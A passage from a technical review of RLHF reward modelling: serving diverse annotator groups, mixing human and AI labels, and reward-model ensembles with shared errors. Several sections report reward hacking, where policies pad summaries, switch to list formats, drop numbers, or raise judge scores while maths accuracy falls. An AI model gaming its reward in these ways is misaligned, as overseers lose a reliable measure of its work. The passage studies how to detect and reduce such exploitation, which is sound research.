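To be this flexible, the method has to sample repeatedly for each answer, and it needs target scores, which preference pairs don't supply. Wang and colleagues therefore make up the scores, always placing the preferred answer the same distance above the rejected one. A model trained on this data can learn that people are divided, but the labels don't show how strongly each side feels.

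### Separate rewards for separate groups

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can fit a separate reward model for each group. Group membership is then no longer part of the hidden context, but differences within each group remain. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity separately among women, men, liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. A reward model fitted only to conservatives' labels would therefore still average over people who disagree considerably.

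Splitting the labels also leaves less data for each model. Dividing 10,000 comparisons among ten groups gives each group 1,000, too few for Gao and colleagues' reward models to do much better than chance. Separate models can reduce this problem by sharing most of their parameters, but errors in the shared parameters can then affect every group's scores.

Developers then have to decide how one policy should serve several groups. A max-min objective looks for the policy π that does best by the group it serves worst:

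$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

where r_g is the reward model for group g. Chua and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, among attempts to handle diverse preferences this way. In the three-answer example, suppose each group gives its first choice 1 point, its second 0.5 and its last 0. A policy that always writes B gives the larger group 0.5 and the smaller group 1. One that writes A a third of the time and B otherwise gives both groups an average of 0.67, so the max-min objective prefers it.

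This result would be the same if the groups made up 99% and 1% of users. That protects minorities, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. The objective also needs both groups' scores to share a zero point, which comparisons don't provide, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores could make the other group look permanently worse off.

It is unclear whether max-min training would make exploitation harder. A bad answer that only one group's reward model scores too highly may not raise the minimum for long, because another group will become the worst off. But at any moment, training follows the scores of the worst-off group, and if that group is small, its reward model may be the least accurate.

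### Models that compare without scoring

A more radical option is to replace single scores with an unrestricted preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. It can represent cycles, which no set of scores can. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Because there is then no score to maximize, some methods look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

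Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that this freedom can leave larger errors for a policy to exploit. Suppose there are K answers to a prompt and each pair gets n labels. A model with a single score per answer can combine everything it learns about that answer from K − 1 different comparisons. An unrestricted model that treats each pair separately has only n labels to learn from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest errors in the predicted preferences are at most

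$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}}\ \text{ (unrestricted)},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}\ \text{ (single scores)}$$

The first bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With 100 answers, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 0.25 and 0.04. The unrestricted model might therefore be wrong by 25 percentage points on some pair, and optimisation could then find that error.

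The argument is suggestive, but it covers only a toy case. It compares upper limits on the errors, and the actual errors could be closer together. It also assumes that people's true preferences fit a single set of scores, which removes the reason for using an unrestricted model. If preferences form a cycle, a model with single scores will be wrong however much data it has. A neural network also doesn't learn each pair separately, because what it learns from one comparison affects its predictions for similar ones. Formenti and colleagues' experiments used labels from an AI system, so they don't address representation.

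### Recruiting a wider range of people

Learning group-specific rewards requires knowing who gave each label, which most datasets don't record. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records it for 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI systems, then held conversations on topics of their choice with up to four models at once, drawn from a pool of 21. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Afterwards they explained their choices and commented on the whole conversation. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to an anonymised profile.

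The team asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected more disagreement. They recruited samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, and ran 33 smaller national studies to balance the sample from the rest of the world. They acknowledge that participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and that all spoke English.

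The survey suggests that a single reward model is most likely to cause trouble on matters of personal values. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether an AI system should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

PRISM's case studies examine questions of representation, including who raises which topics, whether people prefer different models and how the choice of participants affects people's welfare. If a reward model trained on PRISM were harder to exploit, it would be difficult to attribute this to differences in the participants' ratings, because the participants also wrote the prompts. New topics would improve the reward model's coverage even if everyone had identical tastes.

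Ali and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing everyone's items from the same set of prompts and answers. Their 1,095 participants each rated five answers to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The team then fine-tuned seven language models on feedback from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on the study's scale, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049.

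How disagreement was handled had a larger effect. Compared with the original models, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating left an average of three per answer. But averaging leaves only one rating per answer, as majority voting does, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all, so majority voting probably did worse for another reason. If one rater in three finds an answer very toxic, that rating still affects the average, but a majority vote discards it.

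Ali and colleagues conclude that treating disagreement as information improves robustness, but they didn't test whether it makes a reward model harder to exploit. Their main experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They show that the choice of annotators changes a model's behaviour, but not quite that the model represents those annotators better, because GPT-4o-mini scored the results and the original groups never rated the new models. Although GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, a single judge's toxicity scores are an awkward measure when the groups differ on what counts as toxic.

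In a direct test, researchers would recruit a narrow and a broad group of raters to label the same pairs, collect the same number of labels from each group, and train a reward model on each set. They would then optimise a policy against each reward model. To test representation, they could ask new raters from every group whether the policies served them well. To test exploitability, they could track how often factual errors, padding and other faults that all the groups object to appeared as optimisation continued. Broad recruitment would be most likely to help with faults that some groups notice and others miss, such as a false claim about Malaysian history.

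## Combining human and AI judgements

An AI judge can label thousands of pairs of answers in the time a person takes to label a few, so developers have a strong reason to use human judges sparingly. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compared answers against a list of written principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. That work and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) showed that AI labels could replace many human ones.

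*RLAIF vs. RLHF* uses an off-the-shelf language model as its judge. The model reads instructions and two answers, and may write out its reasoning before naming answer 1 or answer 2. The method takes the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to 100%, so a label might be 73% for the first answer. Unlike a person's choice between two buttons, this label shows how sure the judge was.

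AI labels are cheap and sometimes about as good as human ones. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports costs of about $100 for 50,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 Turbo and $720 for human labels on 2,000 comparisons, so each human label cost roughly 180 times as much. On Reddit summaries, the AI judge agreed with the reference human labels 63% of the time, compared with 69% for people. On a set of helpfulness comparisons, the AI judge did slightly better than people, at 72% to 70.1%.

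Pooling all the labels and weighting them equally lets the AI labels dominate, because they are cheaper and therefore more numerous. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 50% of the time, and an AI judge does so 55% of the time. With 1,000 human labels and 100,000 AI labels, the pooled figure is about 54.95%. The human labels alone would give 50%, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Pooling replaces a small random error with a larger systematic one, which collecting more AI labels won't reduce.

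### Sending each pair to the better judge

Developers can instead send each pair to whichever judge is more likely to get it right. In *HRLAIF* (2024), human evaluators checked 500 AI-labelled pairs from each main type of task. For maths, the AI labels were right 55.55% of the time with a basic method and 80.0% with a multi-stage one. The same evaluators estimated that GPT-4 was right about 88% of the time when deciding whether an answer was harmful.

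Differences like these make routing worthwhile. Suppose half of a dataset is maths and half is general conversation. The AI judge is right on 55% of the maths pairs and 85% of the conversation pairs, while people are right on 80% of both. The AI judge alone would label 70% of the pairs correctly, and people alone 80%. If people label the maths and the AI judge labels the conversations, 82.5% of the labels will be correct, with half as much human work as having people label everything. If people label a random half and the AI judge labels the rest, 75% will be correct.

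When the budget for human labels is limited, the best pairs to send to people are those where human accuracy most exceeds AI accuracy. This gap is hard to estimate because developers need pairs with both kinds of label and a trusted way to tell which label is right. Most methods therefore look for signs that the AI judge may be wrong. This can waste human effort on pairs that people also disagree about, such as a choice between a short answer and a long one.

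*RLTHF* (2025) has a general-purpose language model label all the data, then trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model's scores on its own training data help identify labels that are probably wrong. For example, if it scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one, that label doesn't fit the pattern in the others. People correct the suspicious labels, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports that the resulting data is as good as fully human-labelled data, and that the method removes most of the human work.

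In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a cheap AI judge evaluates each pair first, and a stronger one takes over only if the first isn't confident enough. The method sets each judge's confidence threshold to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. A person could also serve as the final judge in this cascade.

Both methods can miss errors that an AI judge makes consistently. A judge that always favours a confident tone may assign high certainty to every choice, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, so it won't flag those labels as suspicious. Having people also check a random sample would reveal such a bias, but it would cost more. These claims are about the quality of labels, not about resistance to optimisation.

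Routing rules also go out of date. The *HRLAIF* figures suggest sending maths to people, but a year later *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) described language models as more efficient and reliable than human annotators on maths and coding questions, because few annotators are experts in every kind of problem.

### Using human-checked pairs to guide AI judges

Liu and colleagues used a small number of human-checked preference pairs to improve AI labelling. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both.

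The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. People then checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team called these human-checked pairs the gold set.

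In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold set. They then looked for new pairs similar to those it found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human label on a gold pair, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The team added eight new pairs for each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, but only one for each gold pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several AI judges labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as worked examples. Each judge answered more than once, and the team combined the answers first for each judge and then across judges. Because this search starts from known mistakes, it can find errors that the reward model makes with confidence, which a search based on the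 judge's uncertainty cannot.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone. One filter kept a pair if its original label matched the output of both this gold model and either the main reward model or the AI judges. When a label did not match the main reward model's output, the AI judges could decide, again with gold pairs in their prompts.

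People checked samples of the filter's decisions and agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%, respectively, no better than with the stronger of the two alone, perhaps because both had learned similar mistakes. With the gold model alone, they were 84% and 88%.

Human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, which suggests about 100,000 in total, or less than 1% of the final dataset.

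The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. On RM-Bench's style tests, it scored 97.0% on easy comparisons and 86.5% on hard ones, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% and 54.0%. The new model was much more robust to changes of style, although it was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Better data can evidently fix much of a fault that some researchers have blamed on that loss.

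### What the people contributed

The team repeated the first stage without human guidance, leaving the filtering to the AI judges and the main reward model. The table shows average benchmark scores after eight rounds from the same starting pool of pairs. "Reversed pairs" are rejected pairs that the team put back with their labels swapped.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72.2 |
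| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 83.0 |

Filtering with human guidance beat filtering without it by 4.8 points, and by 8.5 points when the reversed pairs were included. Reversing a rejected label helps only if the original was wrong, which probably explains why the reversed pairs added much more when people guided the filter.

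In a smaller experiment, most of the benefit came from people and AI systems working on the same pair of answers, not from human judgement alone. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw the AI-written descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The 0.4-point gain may be due to chance, because each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on these subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points.

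Liu and colleagues also compared ways of relabelling the gold set. On objective questions, AI judges alone matched the gold labels 75% of the time and people without AI tools 81%. AI judges with human guidance and retrieved examples reached 93%. On subjective questions the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the combined method, because people using AI tools had produced the gold labels.

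It is less certain how much people contributed to the final result, because the team switched to stronger AI judges towards the end of the project. A combined vote of all the AI judges the team had used averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished reward model. Today's best judges might therefore need less guidance than those in the early rounds.

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, but the team also trained policies. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size lowered it to 31.6. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 40.0 to 52.3 with the new reward model and to 45.9 with the earlier one. AI judges normally score these benchmarks, and they may share some preferences with the AI judges that labelled the training data.

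There is also a little evidence on resistance to optimisation. On questions with checkable answers, nearly all the new reward models picked better answers when they had more to choose from. This is light optimisation, because the benchmark supplies 32 answers per question and best-of-32 has a KL divergence of only about 2.5. The policy results are final scores, so we can't tell from them whether quality had begun to fall before training ended.

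### Correcting the average error

A small human sample can also correct AI labels that nobody has checked. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start with N AI-labelled pairs and a smaller set of n pairs with both kinds of label. If ℓ is the loss on one pair, z the human label and ẑ the AI label, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat z_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\hat z_j)-\ell(z_j)\big]$$

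The second term estimates how misleading the AI labels are for a particular policy. Suppose a policy that writes long answers has a loss of 0.50 on the AI labels. On the doubly labelled pairs, its loss is 0.50 by the AI labels but 0.65 by the human ones. The correction adds the missing 0.15, and the policy no longer looks better than it is. (If the two sets of answers came from different models, the method also reweights the human-labelled pairs to match the others.)

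The correction needs fewer human labels when the AI judge agrees with humans more often. In the team's bound on the reward lost, the term for human labels grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which human and AI labels disagree and n is the number of human labels. If disagreement fell from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many human labels would keep this term the same.

In a test on film reviews, Xia and colleagues trained policies with DPO. The policy trained on the plain mixture wrote a more positive review than the starting model 83.9% of the time. The correction raised this to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from training only on correct labels.

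To imitate AI labels, the researchers reversed 40% of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct labels in a fifth of the dataset. This made the test fairly easy, because random errors do less harm than a real judge's consistent bias towards length or style. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for this task. The comparison also leaves out a policy trained only on the restored fifth, so it can't show how much the noisy labels added.

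### Learning a weight for every pair

An average correction treats the AI judge as a single source, even though its labels may be excellent on coding questions and poor on jokes. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every training pair its own weight and learn the weights from a small trusted set. The reward model, with parameters θ, minimises the weighted loss

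$$L^{w}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss on pair z_i. A weight of 0 removes a pair, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. The best weights are those that produce a reward model with the lowest loss L′ on the trusted set, which the team calls the target set.

To find them, the method calculates how L′ would change if one weight were slightly higher while everything else about training stayed the same. The calculation is simple for a single training step. With a learning rate of α, the step takes the parameters from θ₀ to θ₁, and the chain rule gives

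$$\frac{\partial L'(\theta_1)}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\,\nabla L'(\theta_1)\cdot\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_0)$$

If learning from a pair moves the parameters in a direction that also helps on the target set, the derivative is negative and the pair's weight should rise. Say α is 0.1 and the target gradient is (2, 0). A pair with gradient (1, 1) has a derivative of −0.2, and one with gradient (−1, 1) has a derivative of +0.2. If both weights start at 1, one update against the derivative with a step size of 1 changes them to 1.2 and 0.8, respectively.

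In real training, a pair also affects all later steps, so Driss and colleagues differentiate through long stretches of training, usually 5% to 10% of a run at a time. They update the weights after each stretch and go through the whole run several times. Considering only the next step worked much less well. The method takes a lot of computation, but weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

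The main training set had 155,577 pairs from Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same pairs and agreed with the users 68% of the time. The team learned weights for two targets. The Expert target used 3,000 Arena pairs with specialised prompts, with another 547 held back for testing. The STEM target used 6,796 pairs on maths, science and coding, with another 6,796 for testing. Its labels came from qualified annotators or were based on whether the maths was correct.

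The team trained reward models on 45,000 of the pairs with human labels, on a different 110,000 with Gemini labels, and on both sets together, then tested them on Expert. With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss. Adding the Gemini labels raised it, and the Gemini labels alone gave the highest loss. With learned weights, the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the human labels, and the mixture gave the lowest loss.

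That result is promising, but the measure is loss rather than accuracy, downstream quality or resistance to optimisation. Loss can fall without changing how a reward model ranks answers. For example, a model that is right on 80% of pairs, with a score gap of 3 on every pair, has a loss of about 0.65. Halving all its scores lowers the loss to 0.50, yet best-of-n would still pick the same answers. For comparison, learned weights reduced the loss on STEM from 0.663 to 0.557 when the team trained on all the human pairs.

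Another experiment did measure ranking, using Arena data to compare the order of language models by average reward with their order by human votes. Across nine splits of the models, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights and 0.95 with weights chosen for this purpose. This is evidence that weighting can improve a ranking, but the ranking is based on each model's average reward, in which many errors cancel out.

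The Expert test also favours the human labels, because its labels come from Arena users. Where Gemini was right and the users were wrong, following Gemini would increase the test loss. The learned weights therefore select the AI labels that best predict Arena users' preferences, and those users may reward length or flattery.

### Variety, quantity and curation

The weighted mixture differed from the human set in its size and prompts as well as its judges, so any of these could have contributed to its success. It had 155,000 pairs, compared with 45,000 in the human set. Gemini labelled different pairs from the humans, adding 110,000 new prompts that would have widened coverage whoever had labelled them. No pair had both kinds of label, so a human label could offset a Gemini error only through what the reward model learned from similar pairs.

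The trusted set also accounts for some of the gain, since training with equal weights doesn't use those 3,000 pairs to guide learning. Comparing the weighted mixture with the weighted human set is fairer because both use the same trusted pairs, and the mixture still performs better. The extra AI-labelled pairs were therefore probably useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their number, their prompts or having a different judge.

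Using the trusted pairs for weighting worked better than only training on them. With 33,000 human-labelled pairs and various amounts of STEM data, Driss and colleagues got the lowest test loss for every amount by reserving 250 STEM pairs for weighting and training on the rest. Too much weighting can make results worse, though. With all 155,577 human pairs and the Expert target, the first few updates helped, but later ones improved the fit to the 3,000 trusted pairs while worsening it on the test set.

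Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to an early version of their dataset, but this did not improve on the model they had started with. They also trained reward models on several dozen public preference datasets, separately and all together. The combined dataset had the widest range of prompts, answers and labelling methods, but it averaged 68.9 on the benchmarks, slightly below the best single dataset, at 69.4. Variety of this kind therefore didn't help without curation either. Filtering with human guidance, in contrast, raised the score from 72.2 to 79.0, even though it left less data to train on.

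Curation can introduce new biases. Driss and colleagues tested TracIn, an existing method that estimates each pair's influence on the target and keeps only the most useful pairs. Users preferred the shorter answer in 40.3% of pairs in the full Arena data, but in 80.6% of the tenth that TracIn kept. The reward model trained on that tenth had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The researchers don't claim that length caused the failure, but a reward model could easily learn from such data that shorter is better.

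The curation behind Skywork-Reward-V2 also removed much of the disagreement between people. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't judge, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. The researchers had a practical reason to avoid conflicting labels. In early trials, which they describe as under-studied, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn incidental features such as text formatting.

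## Errors that AI judges and reward models share

The case for combining reward models or AI judges depends on their making different mistakes. Researchers have found that reward models that differ only in their random seeds share many mistakes, as do language models from rival companies. When Liu and colleagues filtered preference labels with two older Skywork reward models together, the results were no better than with the stronger one alone.

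### Reward models from different seeds

The simplest way to make the reward models in an ensemble differ is to change the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the sampling of its training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared changing the seed for pretraining with changing it only for fine-tuning. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations and writing summaries that stay faithful to their source.

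On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. When a reward model picked an answer, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too, while those from other runs scored it much lower. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share many errors.

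Averaging reward models did help. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% when chosen by an average of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when chosen by an average of five with different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the data. PaLM 2 also ranked single reward models worst, but its judgements showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's did.

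### Rules for combining scores

Suppose four reward models score a bad answer at 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and a fifth mistakenly scores it at 4.0. The mean is 1.6, the median 1.0 and the minimum 0.8. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives 0.4, which penalises the answer because the models disagree. These cautious rules can also penalise good answers. If the other four scores were right and the fifth were −2.0, using the minimum would reject a good answer because of one model's error.

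Some rules for combining scores also need the reward models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 2. The minimums are 0 and 2, so the second answer wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the first model's scores doesn't change its ranking, but the minimums become −5 and −6, so the first answer wins. The second answer has the higher mean in both cases. To give the reward models a common zero point, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair.

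After that, the choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, though cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the 2023 study that reproduced the over-optimisation curves with open models, reported better results from cautious scoring than Eisenstein and colleagues did. Two methods reduced over-optimisation: worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO), which subtracts a multiple of the variance between members' scores from their mean. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2023 study used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels. Human labels reflect habits, such as a slight preference for longer summaries,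 that every member of an ensemble can learn.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that maximising the worst case alone tends to produce mediocre answers everywhere. They maximise a compromise instead:

$$J_\lambda = \lambda J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\lambda) J_{\text{min}}$$

J_nominal is the policy's performance under the most trusted reward function, and J_min is its performance under the least favourable one. To save computing power, the method uses several output layers, called heads, on one shared language model. Each head outputs a score and an estimate of its uncertainty, and the head with the lowest uncertainty supplies the nominal reward. The paper reports better benchmark results and more stable long training runs than with standard RLHF.

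Other designs also cut the cost of an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a fixed model, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), a 2024 method, go further and average the members' parameters, so that developers need to run only one model. If the members differ only in their final weight vectors w₁ to w_n, this gives exactly the average of their scores, because

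$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\Big)\cdot h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i\cdot h)$$

An error that all the members share survives this averaging too. Parameters from separately pretrained networks don't generally correspond to one another, so weight averaging normally requires members that share a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the research on both LoRA ensembles and weight averaging covers only such members. These methods therefore save money but give up variety in pretraining, the kind that helped most in the T5 experiments.

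### Mistakes that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues found five patterns in their policies' outputs that the ensembles did not prevent. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format. During reinforcement learning, that share rose to roughly 50% with three of the five ensemble members and with the ensemble itself. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

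Cautious rules don't stop this. Suppose five reward models have learned to add between 0.08 and 0.12 points for each extra sentence. The problem barely shows in training pairs that differ by one or two sentences. If a policy then adds 20 sentences, the five scores rise by between 1.6 and 2.4 points. The models disagree more, but even the lowest score has risen, so using the minimum still rewards the padding, as does using the mean or the median. Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but a policy can move far from that boundary, to answers where all the models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

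### Later tests of ensembles

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tests a new training method and includes UWO as a baseline. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat human-written ones, according to the gold model that labelled the reward models' training pairs. AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions.

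| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | UWO with three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

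On Reddit summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model every time. On AlpacaFarm it did better, but only because training with a single reward model made the policies worse, while training with the ensemble left their quality roughly the same.

The comparison puts ensembles at a slight disadvantage because their reward models were smaller, to keep the total number of parameters similar. It therefore tests whether to split a fixed budget among several models, not whether adding models helps. Even with larger members, however, the ensemble still failed for the smallest Pythia policy. Four of the six UWO results also come from a single training run, and policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters are very small by current standards.

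Drawing evaluators from different model families doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to solve GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without access to the answers. The reward came from four evaluators, which were the Qwen model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each evaluator gave a probability of "Yes" when asked about a solution, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. This average gives a single low probability a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability at 90% and the fourth at 1%, the reward is −1.23, lower than if all four had said 50% (−0.69). Even so, accuracy improved only at first, then fell while the combined reward continued to rise.

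### Disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Developers might hope to spot errors by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this misses. Write judge j's error as c + u_j, where c is common to all J judges and u_j belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent and the u_j have equal variance, averaging divides the variance of the individual errors by J and leaves that of the common error unchanged. The expected disagreement D (the judges' mean squared distance from their average score) is

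$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The common error c doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. If five judges have no common error and individual errors of variance 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of their average error is 0.2. If the common error instead has variance 0.9 and the individual errors have variance 0.1, disagreement falls to 0.08 but the variance of the average error rises to 0.92, so the second panel is much less reliable even though its judges agree more.

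No statistic based only on the scores can recover an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores an answer at 3, the answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and every judge may have overrated it by 2. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as a person's judgement or an automatic check. This may partly explain a 2022 result that Afrin and Shihab cite: Gleave and Irving found that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose which pairs to label was no better than choosing at random.

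Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much a search can exploit the panel. If v is the variance of the judges' average error and the errors are no more extreme than normally distributed ones, the panel overrates the best-of-n answer by at most √(2v log n) on average, plus any constant error for that prompt. Suppose each judge's error has variance 1, half of it shared by all the judges. For a choice among 16 answers, the limit is 2.35 with one judge, 1.82 with five and 1.67 with infinitely many, so about 70% of the single-judge limit remains however many judges are added.

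*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable theorem on how fast averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. But its argument relies on the averaged reward getting closer to the true reward, and averaging can't remove errors that all the models share.

### Measuring shared errors between AI judges

Two accurate judges will often agree simply because they are both right. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of preference pairs and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Error consistency, a measure first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

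$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

where c_obs is the observed rate of agreement on which pairs they get right or wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are the judges' accuracies. Suppose two judges agree on 91% of pairs. If both are 90% accurate, k is 0.5. If both are only 60% accurate, chance would produce 52% agreement, and k is 0.81. The same agreement is evidence of much more similar errors in the second case.

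Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapt error consistency for multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. A preference pair has only one wrong choice, so if the judges give no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

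*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so models could agree more often than random choice predicts even if their errors were independent. The measure wouldn't work for preference pairs, because there is only one wrong answer and two wrong judges always agree.

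### Errors converge as models improve

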